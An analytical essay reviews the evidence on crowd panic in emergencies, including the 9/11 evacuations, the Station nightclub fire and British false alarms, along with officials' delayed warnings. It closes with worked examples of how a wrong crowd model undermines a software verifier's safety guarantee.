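Suppose researchers study 1,000 emergencies with 200 people in each. In 20 of them, people feel trapped because danger is close and the exits seem to be closing. Panic flight breaks out in four of those 20 and nowhere else, and each time 25 people run without regard for others. These invented figures give five different rates of panic.

| What the rate measures | Calculation | Rate |
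|---|---|---|
| Emergencies that included panic flight | 4 / 1,000 | 0.4% |
| Entrapments that included panic flight | 4 / 20 | 20% |
| People who panicked, among everyone | 100 / 200,000 | 0.05% |
| People who panicked, among those in the 20 entrapments | 100 / 4,000 | 2.5% |
| People who panicked, in the four crowds where it happened | 100 / 800 | 12.5% |

A writer could truthfully report either that panic affected one person in 2,000 or that it broke out in one trapped crowd in five. A regional emergency manager who doesn't know what the next disaster will be can use the 0.4 per cent figure. Someone designing a basement nightclub needs the 20 per cent figure, because she has to plan for a fire that blocks the main stairs. For some decisions, either figure leads to the same choice. In the invented example of the hall with two doors, the frank announcement was better as long as the chance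 of a crush was below about 43 per cent, and both figures are well below that.

Auf der Heide, like supporters of the entrapment theory, argues that panic is rare because its causes are rare. If he is right, the overall rate of panic is almost useless for predicting what people do once they are trapped. *Public Panic and Morale*, a re-examination of wartime British government reports on air raids, also found that panic was rare but "arose in defined circumstances".

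Researchers must also decide how many people have to run before an emergency counts as a panic. In the four invented crowds that included panic flight, one person in eight panicked. A researcher who counts only events in which most of the crowd runs would find no panics in the 1,000 emergencies. Real counts probably depend on this choice too, since Auf der Heide reports that when panic occurs, it usually involves few people and is soon over.

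### Definitions that settle the answer in advance

Auf der Heide counts flight as panic only if it is irrational, groundless or hysterical and the person shows complete disregard for others. Hardly anyone in real danger could meet this definition. The woman at the Bataclan who let go of her husband's hand and stepped on bodies as she ran plainly showed no regard for others, but she would not count as panicking, because gunmen were shooting into the crowd and she had good reason to run.

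Mawson points out that observers usually decide afterwards that people panicked, especially if many died, and that the people who ran may disagree. He concludes that the label is arbitrary and prefers to study how intensely people flee.

Ma and colleagues object that a test of rationality makes panic impossible to find, because even extreme behaviour can seem rational to the person doing it. This is a fair criticism, but their own definition makes panic impossible to rule out in a crowd disaster. They define mass panic as disorderly flight that leads to a disastrous result, and hold that any crowd disaster, usually one with more than one death, involves some degree of panic, which they would infer from signs such as how many people lost their shoes. The 48 campus stampedes in China that they cite therefore can't show that panic is common in crowd disasters. Their sample also leaves out the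 days when students used the same stairs safely.

Counting panics requires a definition that lets researchers classify an event as either panic or not panic. "Without regard for others" can work if researchers look for particular acts, such as leaving a companion behind or climbing over someone who has fallen. Auf der Heide reports that when a flood threatened Denver in 1965, 92 per cent of the families who evacuated left together. Another researcher could check that figure without deciding whether the families were rational. However, a family that leaves together may still ignore its neighbours.

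### Missing witnesses and selected cases

When the ferry *Estonia* sank in the Baltic in 1994, 851 people died and 137 survived. Mawson reports that survivors described people forming human chains to reach the upper deck, and men escaping with their wives, mothers or girlfriends. But even if every survivor gave a complete and honest account, there would be none from the 86 per cent of people on board who died, and anyone pushed aside on the stairs was less likely to survive to report it.

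This bias can also make people look less cooperative than they were. At Summerland, all 13 people who died in the Marquee Showbar had been with their slow-moving groups, while nobody who was apart from a group was seriously injured. Interviews with survivors from that bar would therefore under-represent people who stayed with their companions. In a fire where pushing helps people get out, people who pushed will be over-represented among the survivors, though some of them may not say so. It is hard to say which effect is larger, and the answer probably varies between disasters.

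Survivors may also remember themselves as kinder than they were. But some describe an orderly evacuation and still call it a panic, so their memories aren't all biased toward calm.

Auf der Heide notes that most field studies took place in the United States and advises caution in applying them elsewhere. More seriously, many older accounts that made panic seem common may have been written by people who did not see what they described. In *The Myth of Panic with Daniel Nilsson*, a 2024 episode of the Fire Science Show podcast, Nilsson, an expert on human behaviour in fires, reads from a 1917 book by Croker, a New York fire chief. It describes garment workers at the Triangle factory in 1911 trampling each other to escape a fire that was still small. Nilsson asks whether Croker was in the factory at the time or drew his conclusions from the aftermath.

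Researchers who find little panic can answer some of these objections with video, since cameras also record people who later die. The footage from the train carriage and Leytonstone station is hard to dismiss as self-flattery. But it covers only two events and doesn't show a crowd whose last exit was closing.

### The bomb at the Tower of London

D. D. Smith's account of the July 1974 bombing is one of the clearest contrary cases. He classed 20 of the 80 people in the room as acting in panic, twice the rate in the four invented crowds. Smith was there by chance, so he did not pick the event to suit a theory, but he might have had less reason to write about it if everyone had walked out calmly.

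Smith counted 21 families and groups of friends and saw panic in six of them. If all 80 people belonged to these groups, the average group had just under four members, and six groups of that size would contain about 23 people. The 20 people who panicked would then be nearly everyone in those six groups. Smith's totals don't show whether some people had come alone, but they suggest that people panicked alongside their companions. Members of a group were probably standing together, so they were about equally close to the bomb, and frightened parents may have frightened their children. Neither explanation fits the idea that panic begins when the ties between people break.

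It is also unclear how many of the 20 were in panic flight in the narrower sense. Londonist's *When The Tower Of London Was Rocked By A Deadly Bomb* quotes the Constable of the Tower telling the press that he "saw people stumbling out and crying". Some observers would call that panic, though people can stumble and cry without disregarding others. If only four of the 20 ran without regard for others, the rate would be 5 per cent of the room. A model still couldn't ignore that rate if it were common in bombings, but evidence from a single room can't show how common it is.

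### Crowds that ran from false alarms

Barr, Drury and Choudhury (2022) come closer to a count in *Understanding collective flight responses to (mis)perceived hostile threats in Britain 2010-2019*. They searched a database of British news reports for occasions when a crowd wrongly thought it was under attack or in similar danger, and found 126 in ten years. In 26 of these, a second article confirmed that groups of people had run. The triggers included a fight, an exploding e-cigarette, an overheated laptop and a menu board that fell over with a bang.

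Crowds ran in 26 of the 126 reported incidents (21 per cent), but running is not the same as panic flight. Fewer than half of these flights included competitive behaviour such as pushing or trampling, so at most 12 incidents are known to have involved any. The flights injured 19 people in all, 16 of them on Oxford Street in London in November 2017. The fights, explosions and other events that set off the flights injured 47.

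Even 21 per cent is probably too high for false alarms in general. Newspapers are more likely to report dramatic incidents, and Barr and colleagues think their news search missed a great many in which nobody ran. For example, it found only one false alarm in Northern Ireland, where police recorded 363 hoax bomb alerts in 2010 alone. Hoaxes differ from misheard bangs, and people there may have grown used to both, but the gap shows how much a news search can miss. If Britain had ten times as many incidents without running as newspapers reported, crowds would have run in only 2.5 per cent of all incidents.

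The rate also changed over time, so the decade's average of 2.6 flights a year can be a poor guide to a particular year. None of the 26 flights took place in the first four years, and ten took place in 2017, a year of deadly attacks in London and Manchester. *Explaining a collective false alarm*, which draws on interviews with 39 people about the Oxford Street incident, found that awareness of recent attacks had made them more likely to interpret an ambiguous signal as a threat.

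In *Is it right to say people caught in a terror scare 'panic'?*, the psychologists Reicher and Drury argue that fleeing such an alert can be reasonable, and the British government advises people to run in an attack of this kind. But the figures on pushing and injuries are more direct evidence of whether people disregarded each other, and they suggest that most did not disregard others badly enough to cause harm.

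Video provides only limited evidence of how rare panic is. Barr and colleagues examined 124 clips and 250 articles about the 26 flights, and noted running, screaming and pushing more often in the articles than in the clips. Reporters may have exaggerated, but the clips may also miss some of this behaviour, because people fighting their way to a door seldom stop to film, and those who do film may start late. Barr and colleagues say that their method does not support strong statements about how common each behaviour was.

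They also suggest that injuries may have been few because most of these flights were small and people did not run for long. The fatal flight in Turin began in a fairly enclosed square. The British cases therefore support calling serious harm "rare" when a crowd runs through a station or shopping centre with several exits, but they are much weaker evidence about a crowd with one exit.

### What shoppers said they would do

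A recent survey seems to show that people are far less helpful than the field studies suggest. For *Visitor responses to emergency evacuation*, Akbarzadeh, Moshashaei and colleagues (2025) questioned 749 visitors to the Grand Bazaar in Tabriz, Iran. According to their summary, 44.2 per cent "reported engaging in" competitive behaviour such as pushing, and only 8.4 per cent showed a strong willingness to help others.

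The survey measured intentions in a hypothetical emergency. Visitors to the bazaar rated how likely they would be to do various things, on a five-point scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely". The 8.4 per cent are those who said they would be very likely to help. Another 24.8 per cent said "likely", bringing the total to about a third. Akbarzadeh and colleagues also report that 66.8 per cent were unwilling to help, but that figure includes the 25.9 per cent who gave a neutral answer.

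The figures for pushing don't agree either. The detailed results put the share who said they were likely or very likely to push at 37.8 per cent, not 44.2. If each answer is scored from 0 for "very unlikely" to 100 for "very likely", the average is about 46 for helping and 44 for pushing, so these visitors thought they were about as likely to push as to help.

People are poor at predicting how they will behave in a fire. They may be modest, or picture the panic they have seen in films. Akbarzadeh and colleagues suggest that visitors saw each other as strangers with no shared identity, but the questionnaire didn't measure this. In Drury's theory, strangers acquire a shared identity by facing danger together, which they don't do while answering a questionnaire. The survey is still useful because it covers a crowded old market outside the countries where most of the field research took place.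 It would be more useful if researchers could compare the answers with video of a real evacuation there.

### Why deaths in a dense crowd are not evidence of panic

In October 2022 more than 150 people died in Itaewon, a nightlife district of Seoul, when a Halloween crowd packed a narrow alley. They were not fleeing from anything when the alley filled, yet people often call disasters like this stampedes or mass panics.

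In a crush, people at the back can't see what is happening at the front, so they keep moving forward, and those at the front can't retreat. Schadschneider and colleagues cite observations of the 2006 pilgrimage to Mecca, where waves of stopping and starting passed back through a tightly packed crowd every 45 seconds for 20 minutes. The pressure in such a crowd can stop people from breathing. According to Ma and colleagues, most deaths in stampedes are from asphyxia, so the deaths alone don't prove that anyone was trampled.

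In such a crush, people become terrified because they can't move or breathe. A reporter who arrives later hears about the screaming, sees the dead, and can easily assume that the terror came first. Schadschneider and colleagues observe that public discussion tends to blame panic, but expert inquiries often find that there was no panic or that something else caused it. They cite the deaths at the Bergisel stadium in Austria in 1999 and on a footbridge at Akashi in Japan in 2001, where the space was too small for the crowd.

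Researchers should count crushes like the one in Itaewon neither as panics nor as evidence of calm. People packed too tightly to move can't run, however frightened they are, so their failure to run doesn't show what they would have done with room to move.

Some crowds flee first and get crushed afterwards. Haghani, Coughlan and colleagues (2023), in *A roadmap for the future of crowd safety research and practice*, complain that scientists and journalists often misuse the word "stampede", but they accept that stampedes sometimes occur. An investigator can usually distinguish a stampede from other crowd crushes by asking whether people were running from a perceived threat before the crowd became dangerously dense.

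### How many events a one-in-a-thousand claim would need

Suppose researchers had settled on a definition and a set of comparable events, and had found no panic in any of them. The limit of about 3/n that applied to people in the Barsebäck survey applies to events too, and it is easy to derive. If the chance of panic in each event is p, and the events are independent, the chance of seeing none in n events is

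(1 − p)ⁿ

The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p that makes this equal to 0.05. Any higher value would make a run of n events without a panic less than 5 per cent likely. Taking logarithms, and using the fact that log(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, gives

p ≈ 3 / n

To show that panic occurs in fewer than one event in 1,000, researchers would need about 3,000 comparable events with no panics, or about 4,700 with one. If they would have noticed only half of all panics, they would need 6,000 events with no recorded panics.

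| Comparable events, none with panic | Upper bound on the chance of panic |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 14 | 19% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 500 | 0.6% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

(The top two rows use the exact formula, because 3/n is too rough for so few events.)

The Disaster Research Center's record doesn't quite fit the rule, which assumes no panics, because Quarantelli reports "very few marginal instances" in about 700 studies. If that means three, the upper bound on the rate of panic is about 1.1 per cent, or one disaster in 90. Most people would call that rare, but it is about 11 times as high as one in 1,000.

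The n in the formula is the number of events. Using the number of people instead would make the bound far too low. Sixty of the 80 people at the Tower of London did not panic, but their reactions were not independent, because they were all in one room, reacting to the same explosion and to each other.

There is much less evidence about trapped crowds. Even if the people at Beverly Hills, at Summerland and on the *Estonia* all felt trapped and did not fall into mass panic, three such events rule out only a rate above 63 per cent. If one emergency in 50 traps people, as in the invented example, the center's 700 studies would include about 14 entrapments. Even if none of those involved mass panic, the upper bound would still be 19 per cent. Researchers would have to study about 150,000 emergencies to find the 3,000 entrapments needed to support a claim of one in a thousand.

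## Late starts, searches for companions and withheld warnings

Even if trapped crowds seldom panic, they don't always get out. People who behave sensibly and kindly can run out of time while they find out what is wrong, look for a friend or wait for an announcement that nobody makes. A modeller who replaces panic with realistic cooperation in a simulation may therefore predict more deaths.

### Why people start late

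Drury, Novelli and Stott note in *Psychological disaster myths in the perception and management of mass emergencies* that people may have good reasons to underreact to alarms, since fires are unlikely and most alarms are false or tests.

Suppose she knows that about one alarm in 50 is a real fire. When the bell rings, she puts the chance of a fire at 2 per cent and finishes her email. Then she smells smoke. If people smell smoke in 90 per cent of real fires and 3 per cent of false alarms, Bayes' rule (the standard way to revise a probability in the light of evidence) gives the chance of a fire as

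(0.02 × 0.9) / (0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.03) = 0.38

That is enough to make her get up and ask a colleague, but perhaps not enough to make her leave. Suppose that instead of smelling smoke, she hears staff announce a fire on the third floor. If staff say this in 80 per cent of real fires but in only one false alarm in 1,000, the chance of a fire rises to 94 per cent. With these invented figures, a plain announcement could save her several minutes of asking around.

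Galea and Blake (2004), in *Collection and Analysis of Human Behaviour Data appearing in the mass media*, gathered more than 250 published accounts of the attack on the World Trade Center on 11 September 2001, covering 260 people in the two towers. On average, people reported doing three things before they started to leave. About 72 per cent of these actions were attempts to communicate or to find out what had happened, by television, radio, email or telephone, or by going to a window.

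Some people also finished ordinary tasks. About a quarter of the survivors reported collecting belongings, usually from their own desks, but a few went back to an office some distance away. A fifth of those who described their actions made telephone calls. Three quarters of the calls were to family, mostly to say the caller was all right.

NIST, the US standards institute that investigated the disaster, has better figures on how long people took to start leaving, because it telephoned 803 survivors chosen at random from lists of people with badges for the towers.

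| Where people were | Source | Time before they started to leave |
|---|---|---|
| North tower, ground floor to floor 76 | NIST | Median of 3 minutes |
| North tower, floors 77 to 91, near the impact | NIST | Median of 5 minutes |
| Both towers | Galea and Blake, 115 people | 60% within about 5 minutes; 13% took more than about 17 |

People near the impact saw the worst of the damage but took longer to start leaving than people far below. In the north tower, the best predictors of how long people delayed were their floor, whether they had encountered signs such as smoke or damage, and whether they looked for more information. This is hard to reconcile with a model in which stronger signs of danger simply make people leave sooner.

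### When a few minutes matter

The first plane hit the north tower at 8:46, and the tower stood for another 102 minutes. Nobody above the 91st floor got out, because the impact had destroyed all three staircases there. Nearly everyone lower down survived. Galea and Blake estimated that people came down about two floors a minute. At that rate, someone on the 80th floor needed about 40 minutes on the stairs, so a five-minute delay at the start was rarely fatal.

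People on the upper floors of the south tower had 16 minutes to leave before the second plane struck, just before 9:03, though they didn't know it. The lowest floor the plane hit was the 78th. According to NIST, about three quarters of the people above that floor had already got below the impact zone. At least 18 others came down afterwards by the one staircase that was still passable. About 630 people from the tower died, and only 11 of them had started the morning below the 78th floor. Most of the others could probably have lived if they had gone downstairs a quarter of an hour earlier.

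Some had lost time waiting for lifts. At about 9:00, an announcement told people in the south tower to return to their offices. Another, within a minute of the impact, told them to start leaving if conditions on their floor warranted it. Whoever made the first announcement could not have known that a second plane was coming, but the instruction was a harmful mistake, and many survivors named it as an obstacle to their escape.

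Galea and Blake found that people in the south tower started to leave sooner than those in the north tower, despite this announcement. But the comparison is biased because people on the south tower's upper floors who started late mostly died, so the surviving witnesses are disproportionately those who left promptly. This bias is much smaller in the north tower, where late starters below the impact usually survived as well. The published accounts also came mainly from people high up in the towers, and journalists did not choose them at random.

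A late start may matter less when a staircase is already full, because the person joins the end of a queue she would have stood in anyway. NIST simulated a phased evacuation, in which only people on the floor with the fire and the floors next to it move, going down to three floors below the fire. This took 4 minutes if everyone started at once and 11 if people delayed by up to 10 minutes. In a simulation that cleared a whole undamaged tower of 8,800 people, the total ranged only from 52 to 71 minutes, depending on the software and the delays.

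### Friends at work and order on the stairs

In February 1993, a bomb below the World Trade Center plaza killed six workers and forced tens of thousands of people to leave the complex. Fahy and Proulx (1997), in *Human Behavior In The World Trade Center Evacuation*, asked roughly 1,600 members of the towers' fire safety teams what they had done, and over 400 replied. The replies let them compare when people in each tower responded and what they did first. These respondents had safety duties, so they may have reacted differently from other office workers.

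Vigo, Aguirre and Wenger (1998) used another survey, of 415 people who worked at the center, to test emergent norm theory. The theory predicts that larger groups and groups with existing ties take longer to agree on what to do. Both factors affected when people left, as predicted. Aguirre adds that people who knew and cared for their colleagues took longest to start. A model should therefore give a floor of close colleagues a longer pre-movement time than a floor of strangers, even though the colleagues will probably help each other more once they are moving.

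Based on NIST's account of the 1993 evacuation, clearing the north tower's offices took three or four times as long as people had before the tower collapsed in 2001, and freeing the last person from the lifts took about twice as long again. If an attack in 1993 had brought the tower down as quickly, many people might have died inside even without any panic.

People on the stairs in 2001 mostly behaved well. In several accounts that Galea and Blake collected from the north tower, uninjured people moved into single file so that others could bring the injured down beside them. None of the survivors described doing anything that amounted to panic, but they mentioned five incidents in which other people may have panicked. Aguirre cites another analysis of survivors' stories, which found that people passed information and supplies up and down the stairs and did not cut in line. According to Scientific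 American's *Crowd Control*, an architect and a construction inspector on the 88th and 89th floors of the north tower broke down doors and cleared rubble, which allowed at least 50 people to escape, and both men died after staying to help others.

The obstacles survivors named most often were crowded stairs, firefighters coming up, a lack of instructions and slower or injured people ahead of them. Orderly behavior doesn't increase the capacity of a staircase, and the 2001 evacuation succeeded partly because the towers were less than half full. NIST estimated that if each tower had held 19,800 people, about 14,000 would have been unable to get out in time, even at the rates people achieved that day.

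### People who looked for each other at the Station

In February 2003, stage fireworks set fire to the foam lining the Station, a nightclub in West Warwick, Rhode Island. Aguirre reports that 465 people were inside and 100 of them died, while *Mutual Information for the Detection of Crush* cites estimates of 440 to 460 people inside. Thick, poisonous smoke filled the building in under a minute, and within 90 seconds a crush had formed at the main exit.

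Many people had come with friends, partners or relatives but weren't standing with them. Aguirre reports that most of the women were near the dance area, far from the usable exits, while the men in their groups were at the bar on the opposite side. When the fire began, they went looking for each other. Some had been closer to other exits, which went unused. The affiliation account predicts this kind of search.

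Survivors said that they had not panicked but that people around them had. The state's chief medical officer told Aguirre that the bodies showed no marks of blows or other violence. This suggests that people did not beat their way to the door, but it is weaker evidence about pushing, since people in a crush can die from pressure that leaves no such marks. Searching for companions was one of several causes of death, along with narrow routes, a lack of sprinklers, poor exit signs and staff blocking some of the exits.

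People who had come alone took some of the shortest routes out and had the lowest death rates. Groups of four or more had the highest. A group that waits for all its members is only as fast as the last of them. If each person has a one in ten chance of being in the toilets or on the phone when the alarm sounds, a person on her own has a 10 per cent chance of a late start. For a group of six who won't leave without each other, the chance is 47 per cent, because

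1 − 0.9⁶ = 0.47

The group then has to stay together on the way out. Scientific American notes that some families at Summerland died because they moved at the pace of their slowest member.

### What the correlations measure

Aguirre reports a correlation of 0.86 at the Station between the size of a group and its members' chances of dying. For the fire at the Beverly Hills Supper Club, he gives 0.791, from work by Feinberg and Johnson. A correlation of 1 would mean that risk rises with group size in a perfectly straight line, so both correlations look very strong.

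The strength of these correlations depends on what the researchers correlated. Aguirre doesn't say whether the figures compare individual people, separate groups, or averages for all groups of the same size. They are very unlikely to compare individuals. If 0.86 were a correlation across individuals, the size of someone's group would account for about three quarters of the variation in who lived and who died, and where people stood or which door they chose could explain little of it. It seems more likely that the figures compare averages.

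Averages can produce a high correlation from a modest effect. In this invented example, 100 people came in groups of each size.

| Group size | Deaths per 100 people |
|---|---|
| 1 | 12 |
| 2 | 10 |
| 3 | 16 |
| 4 | 14 |
| 5 | 18 |
| 6 | 20 |

Across the six rows, the correlation between group size and the death rate is 0.89, which measures how closely the averages fit a straight line. This is compatible with group size being a poor predictor of whether a given person died. Across the 600 individuals, the correlation between a person's group size and whether she died is only 0.08.

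If the real figures also came from only six size classes, they would be imprecise. A correlation of 0.791 across six points has a plausible range of about −0.06 to 0.98, so size and risk could still be unrelated. A correlation also doesn't show how steeply risk rises. It could be the same whether the death rate rose from 12 to 20 per cent or from 2 to 80 per cent.

Counting groups with at least one death, rather than individual deaths, could make larger groups look more dangerous even if group size had no effect. Suppose everyone has an independent 20 per cent chance of dying, whatever the size of their group. The count would then include 20 per cent of people on their own and 59 per cent of groups of four. Aguirre's wording suggests that he means individual members' chances, which would avoid this error.

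The number of groups at the Station is also uncertain. Aguirre's review mentions 212, but the categories of companions it lists add up to only 421 people, and 212 groups of two or more would require at least 424. Some of the "groups" may therefore be people who came alone. Aguirre, Torres and colleagues (2011) used 179 groups in the main analysis of the original study.

That analysis is more helpful than the correlations for working out why groups died. Aguirre and colleagues found that the number of dead and injured in a group depended on how far apart its members were when the fire started, how many close relationships they had, how many had visited the club before and how long their routes out were. Larger groups tended to be more spread out, with a correlation of 0.85 between size and distance. A large group standing together by the door might therefore have been safer than a couple on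 opposite sides of the room.

At Beverly Hills, if one member of a group died, the others were likely to die as well, according to Scientific American. Feinberg and Johnson (2001), in *Primary Group Size and Fatality Risk in a Fire Disaster*, asked whether deaths were spread evenly among groups of the same size. If they were not, a few large parties at badly placed tables could account for much of the pattern. Aguirre also mentions the sociologist Benjamin Cornwell's suggestion that divisions within a group matter more than its size.

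The finding still matters, because researchers found the same pattern in two fires and a plausible mechanism explains it. But it doesn't justify multiplying someone's risk by the number of friends she came with. A modeller would do better to simulate where companions are, how long people search for them and whether they leave if they can't find each other.

### How fear of panic delays a warning

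People can't start looking for their companions or the exit until they know something is wrong. Officials who expect mass panic may delay a warning, make it sound less serious, or put it in code.

In March 1979, a reactor at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Clarke writes that representatives of the company that ran the plant failed to tell the public, and even government officials, how serious the situation was, because they wanted to "ease the level of panic and concern". Failing to tell the officials was arguably worse, since they had to decide whether people should leave. The case does not show how many people were put at risk because this information was withheld.

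Clarke also describes how the US Army played down accidents while it was destroying its chemical weapons. Mustard gas and sarin escaped, and the Army's representatives assured people each time that there was no danger. Researchers at the University of Arizona found that many people did not trust the Army's promises. If a serious leak happens, they may not believe a true warning from the Army.

Event stewards and building managers sometimes use coded warnings so that staff can alert each other over a loudspeaker without alarming the public. Drury and colleagues cite a call for "Inspector Sands" as one example. These codes can save time if staff use them to start an evacuation, but they do harm if staff investigate while everyone else carries on as normal.

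Sime (1999), in *Crowd facilities, management and communications in disasters*, used official inquiries to examine why the public is so often warned late of danger. He links the delays to misconceptions about panic, but also to building design, available technology and building management. Equipment failure can also block a warning that nobody meant to withhold. In the north tower in 2001, staff in the lobby repeatedly tried to order an evacuation, but the impact had damaged the equipment and nobody upstairs heard them.

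Sime also drew on five evacuations of the Newcastle underground station, which he and Proulx had modelled on the King's Cross fire. Two of the runs used the bell and announcements without extra staff. Of these two, Proulx and Sime judged only the one with clear instructions quick and safe. Extra staff therefore can't explain the difference, although whoever made the announcements may have improved with practice.

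The trial supports telling passengers both that there is an emergency and which way to go. If smoke were already coming down the escalator, it would probably frighten them even without an announcement, and directions would be more useful to them.

### What police, safety staff and stewards believe

Few researchers have asked officials whether they believe in mass panic. Drury, Novelli and Stott surveyed 448 people in the UK, including police officers, football stewards and other safety professionals such as emergency planners and coastguards. Respondents rated statements from 1 (disagree strongly) to 7 (agree strongly), so an average of 4 is neutral.

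| Group | People | Crowds panic in emergencies | People underestimate the danger | Officials should restrict information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police officers | 115 | 4.07 | 4.62 | 2.76 |
| Civilian safety professionals | 46 | 3.86 | 4.53 | 3.00 |
| Football stewards | 120 | 5.77 | 4.49 | 3.75 |
| General public | 89 | 5.30 | 4.20 | 3.47 |
| Students | 78 | 5.42 | 3.80 | 3.38 |

The police and the safety professionals were neutral on whether crowds panic, while the stewards clearly agreed that they do. The stewards' view matters because they are often the first people a crowd can ask. But every group, including the stewards, tended to reject restricting information. Every group also agreed both that people cooperate in emergencies and that fear and rumour spread through crowds by "contagion", so many people evidently hold both views.

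Across the whole sample, people who believed more strongly in mass panic were more willing to restrict information, and that belief accounted for 19 per cent of the variation in their willingness. This supports the claim that fear of panic encourages secrecy, but a survey can't show which attitude came first, and other factors account for most of the variation. Answering a questionnaire is also very different from deciding what to announce during a fire.

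Drury and colleagues reached many of the police and safety professionals through sympathetic colleagues and training organisations, so these respondents may have known more about the research than their peers. Personal experience of emergencies seemed to make no difference to people's views, but more than half of the sample gave no usable answer about their experience.

The results suggest that, at least in Britain, persuading senior professionals to favour openness may no longer be the main problem. Old procedures, coded messages and untrained stewards could still delay a warning that the person in charge is willing to give.

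### Elite panic after Hurricane Katrina

All five groups in the survey also agreed that the emergency services are less prone to panic than the crowd. But critics of official disaster responses argue that the people in charge are sometimes the ones who lose their judgement. They use "elite panic" to mean the fear that officials and other powerful people have of the public, and the harm they do because of it.

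Their main example is Hurricane Katrina, which flooded New Orleans in August 2005 and was followed by reports of looting, brutality and mayhem. Scientific American summarises an investigation by the sociologist Kathleen Tierney and her colleagues, who concluded that these stories were "disaster myths". People had taken food for their families and neighbours when shops could not take payment and no rescuers were in sight, and they had organised themselves surprisingly well.

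Drury and colleagues cite Tierney's work and a book by the writer Rebecca Solnit for the further claim that officials used exaggerated beliefs about looting to justify a military response instead of a humanitarian one. If so, the false belief not only insulted survivors but also reduced the help they received, because soldiers guarding shops can't hand out water at the same time.

The survey fits this account. People who believed that disasters bring civil disorder were more likely to favour coercion, and the belief explained 23 per cent of the variation in their answers. But it is harder to prove that false beliefs caused the military response than to prove that officials held them, because a government may also send soldiers to a flooded city for their helicopters, boats and trucks.

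"Elite panic" is also a questionable name. The officials in New Orleans did not flee without regard for others, and nobody has shown that they were too frightened to think. They may have believed false reports. Researchers who object when journalists call every frightened crowd a panic should be as careful with the word when they describe governments. "Unfounded fear of the public" is a clumsier term, but researchers can test whether it applies.

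### The case for caution

Officials can have good reasons to withhold a warning that are unrelated to fear of a stampede. In the first minutes, they may not know what has happened. If they announce a fire every time a detector goes off, people will learn to ignore the announcements. The office worker was 94 per cent sure of a fire after the announcement because staff almost never made one by mistake. If they had made one in every ten false alarms, she would have been only 14 per cent sure.

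A mistaken warning can also hurt people directly. Crowds in Britain have run from harmless noises, and 16 people were injured in the false alarm on Oxford Street in 2017. An official who wrongly warns thousands of shoppers about a gunman could cause a similar flight, even if most shoppers look after each other as they run.

The strongest argument for caution about warnings is that people may leave when they don't need to. Suppose 4,000 households near a chemical plant are in danger, and the only road out carries 2,000 cars an hour. At one car per household, they can all leave in two hours. If another 8,000 households who are in no danger set off at the same time, the last family at risk may need six hours. This delay involves no panic, because the extra drivers are acting sensibly on a warning that did not tell them to stay at home.

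Tall buildings have the same problem. NIST's phased evacuation took 4 to 11 minutes, but clearing a full tower of 19,800 people took at least 92 to 112 minutes. If everyone heads for the stairs, people close to the fire may have to queue behind others who were safe where they were. A planner can therefore have good reason to ask most occupants to stay put, even though a similar request had terrible consequences in the south tower.

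These are arguments for accurate and specific warnings. A message that names the floors or streets to evacuate, and explains why everyone else should wait, can reduce unnecessary departures. A vague message leaves everyone to guess, and some people in danger will guess wrongly. Officials who don't yet know enough to be specific can still say what they know and when they will give the next update. That gives people less reason to spend the first minutes searching for information, though it can't tell them which way to go.

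## How a wrong assumption about crowds breaks a safety guarantee

Officials who hold back a warning for fear of a stampede usually think they are being careful. Software that checks warnings against a model of the crowd can make the same mistake if the model wrongly assumes that people will panic, and its approval of holding back a warning may look more trustworthy because it is based on a calculation.

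### What the guarantee promises

Suppose a system that controls the loudspeakers in a hall is considering an action a, such as a particular announcement. Failure means that someone is still inside when the available time runs out. In the framework that Dalrymple and colleagues set out, a safety guarantee for this action can take the form

probability of failure under M, given a ≤ e

where M is the world model and e is the largest risk the designers will accept. The inequality holds only inside M.

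To carry the guarantee over to the real hall, someone has to limit how far M can be from the truth. A standard measure is the total variation distance, which is the largest gap between the probabilities that two descriptions give to any single event. Suppose that, for action a, the distance between M's predictions and the true distribution of outcomes is at most d. Failure is one of the events, so the two can't disagree about its probability by more than d, and therefore

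true probability of failure, given a ≤ e + d

If the verifier calculates a 0.5 per cent risk of failure and the model may be off by up to 3 percentage points, the designers can promise only that the risk is at most 3.5 per cent. To promise 1 per cent, they would have to show that the model is off by no more than 0.5 points.

This bound can be too pessimistic, because d includes errors that don't matter. A model that is wrong about which of two identical doors people prefer may have a large d and still correctly predict when the last person gets out. A more serious problem is that d can differ between actions. Hundreds of drills with a bell could show that a model predicts very well how people respond to a bell, while its error for a spoken fire warning remains almost unknown.

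Dalrymple and colleagues give a related calculation for a model that may go wrong a little at each step. If the chance of an error is at most ε per step, a plan that is provably safe in the model for n steps should be safe in reality with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

Small chances of error add up quickly during an evacuation. If an evacuation takes 450 seconds, divided into one-second steps, and the chance of an error is one in 1,000 at each step, the formula guarantees only a 64 per cent chance of success. A 99 per cent guarantee would require an error rate of about one in 45,000 per step.

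When modeling crowds, it is probably more useful to consider one large error than many small ones, because a model that is wrong about whether people will push is likely to be wrong about the whole evacuation.

### Two warnings and two models

Another invented hall has 600 people inside. The available time is 450 seconds, and everyone needs 40 seconds to walk to the doors. The system can either give a plain warning at once (action A) or wait 120 seconds and then give a vague message (action B).

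Engineers have built two world models. In the panic model, a plain warning makes everyone rush for the doors and jam them, while a vague message keeps people calm and they leave promptly. In the social model, nobody jams the doors, but people ask each other what is happening and look for their friends, which takes longer when the message is vague.

| Action | Panic model | Social model |
|---|---|---|
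| A: plain warning at once | Everyone starts at 30 seconds; the doors let through 1.2 people per second | People start at an even rate between 30 and 240 seconds; 2.5 people per second |
| B: vague message after 120 seconds | Everyone starts 30 seconds after the message; 2.5 people per second | People start at an even rate between 30 and 360 seconds after the message; 2.5 people per second |

The required times, in seconds, are

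A, panic model: 30 + 40 + 600/1.2 = 570

B, panic model: 120 + 30 + 40 + 600/2.5 = 430

A, social model: 30 + 40 + 600/2.5 = 310

B, social model: 120 + 360 + 40 = 520

The last sum includes no queueing time because, after the vague message, people reach the doors at about 1.8 per second, which the doors can handle. The last person to start is therefore the last person out. After the plain warning, people in the social model arrive at almost 2.9 per second, slightly more than the doors can handle, so a queue forms and lasts until the end.

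The verifier passes B and rejects A under the panic model, and does the reverse under the social model. Using the wrong model would be about equally deadly either way. If the panic model is right, A leaves 144 people inside at the time limit, and if the social model is right, B leaves 127.

Both models predict a definite outcome, so the approved action has zero probability of failure under the model used to approve it. If the other model is the true one, d is 1 and the upper bound on the probability of failure is 100 per cent, so the bound provides no guarantee of safety.

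### Why assuming panic is not the cautious choice

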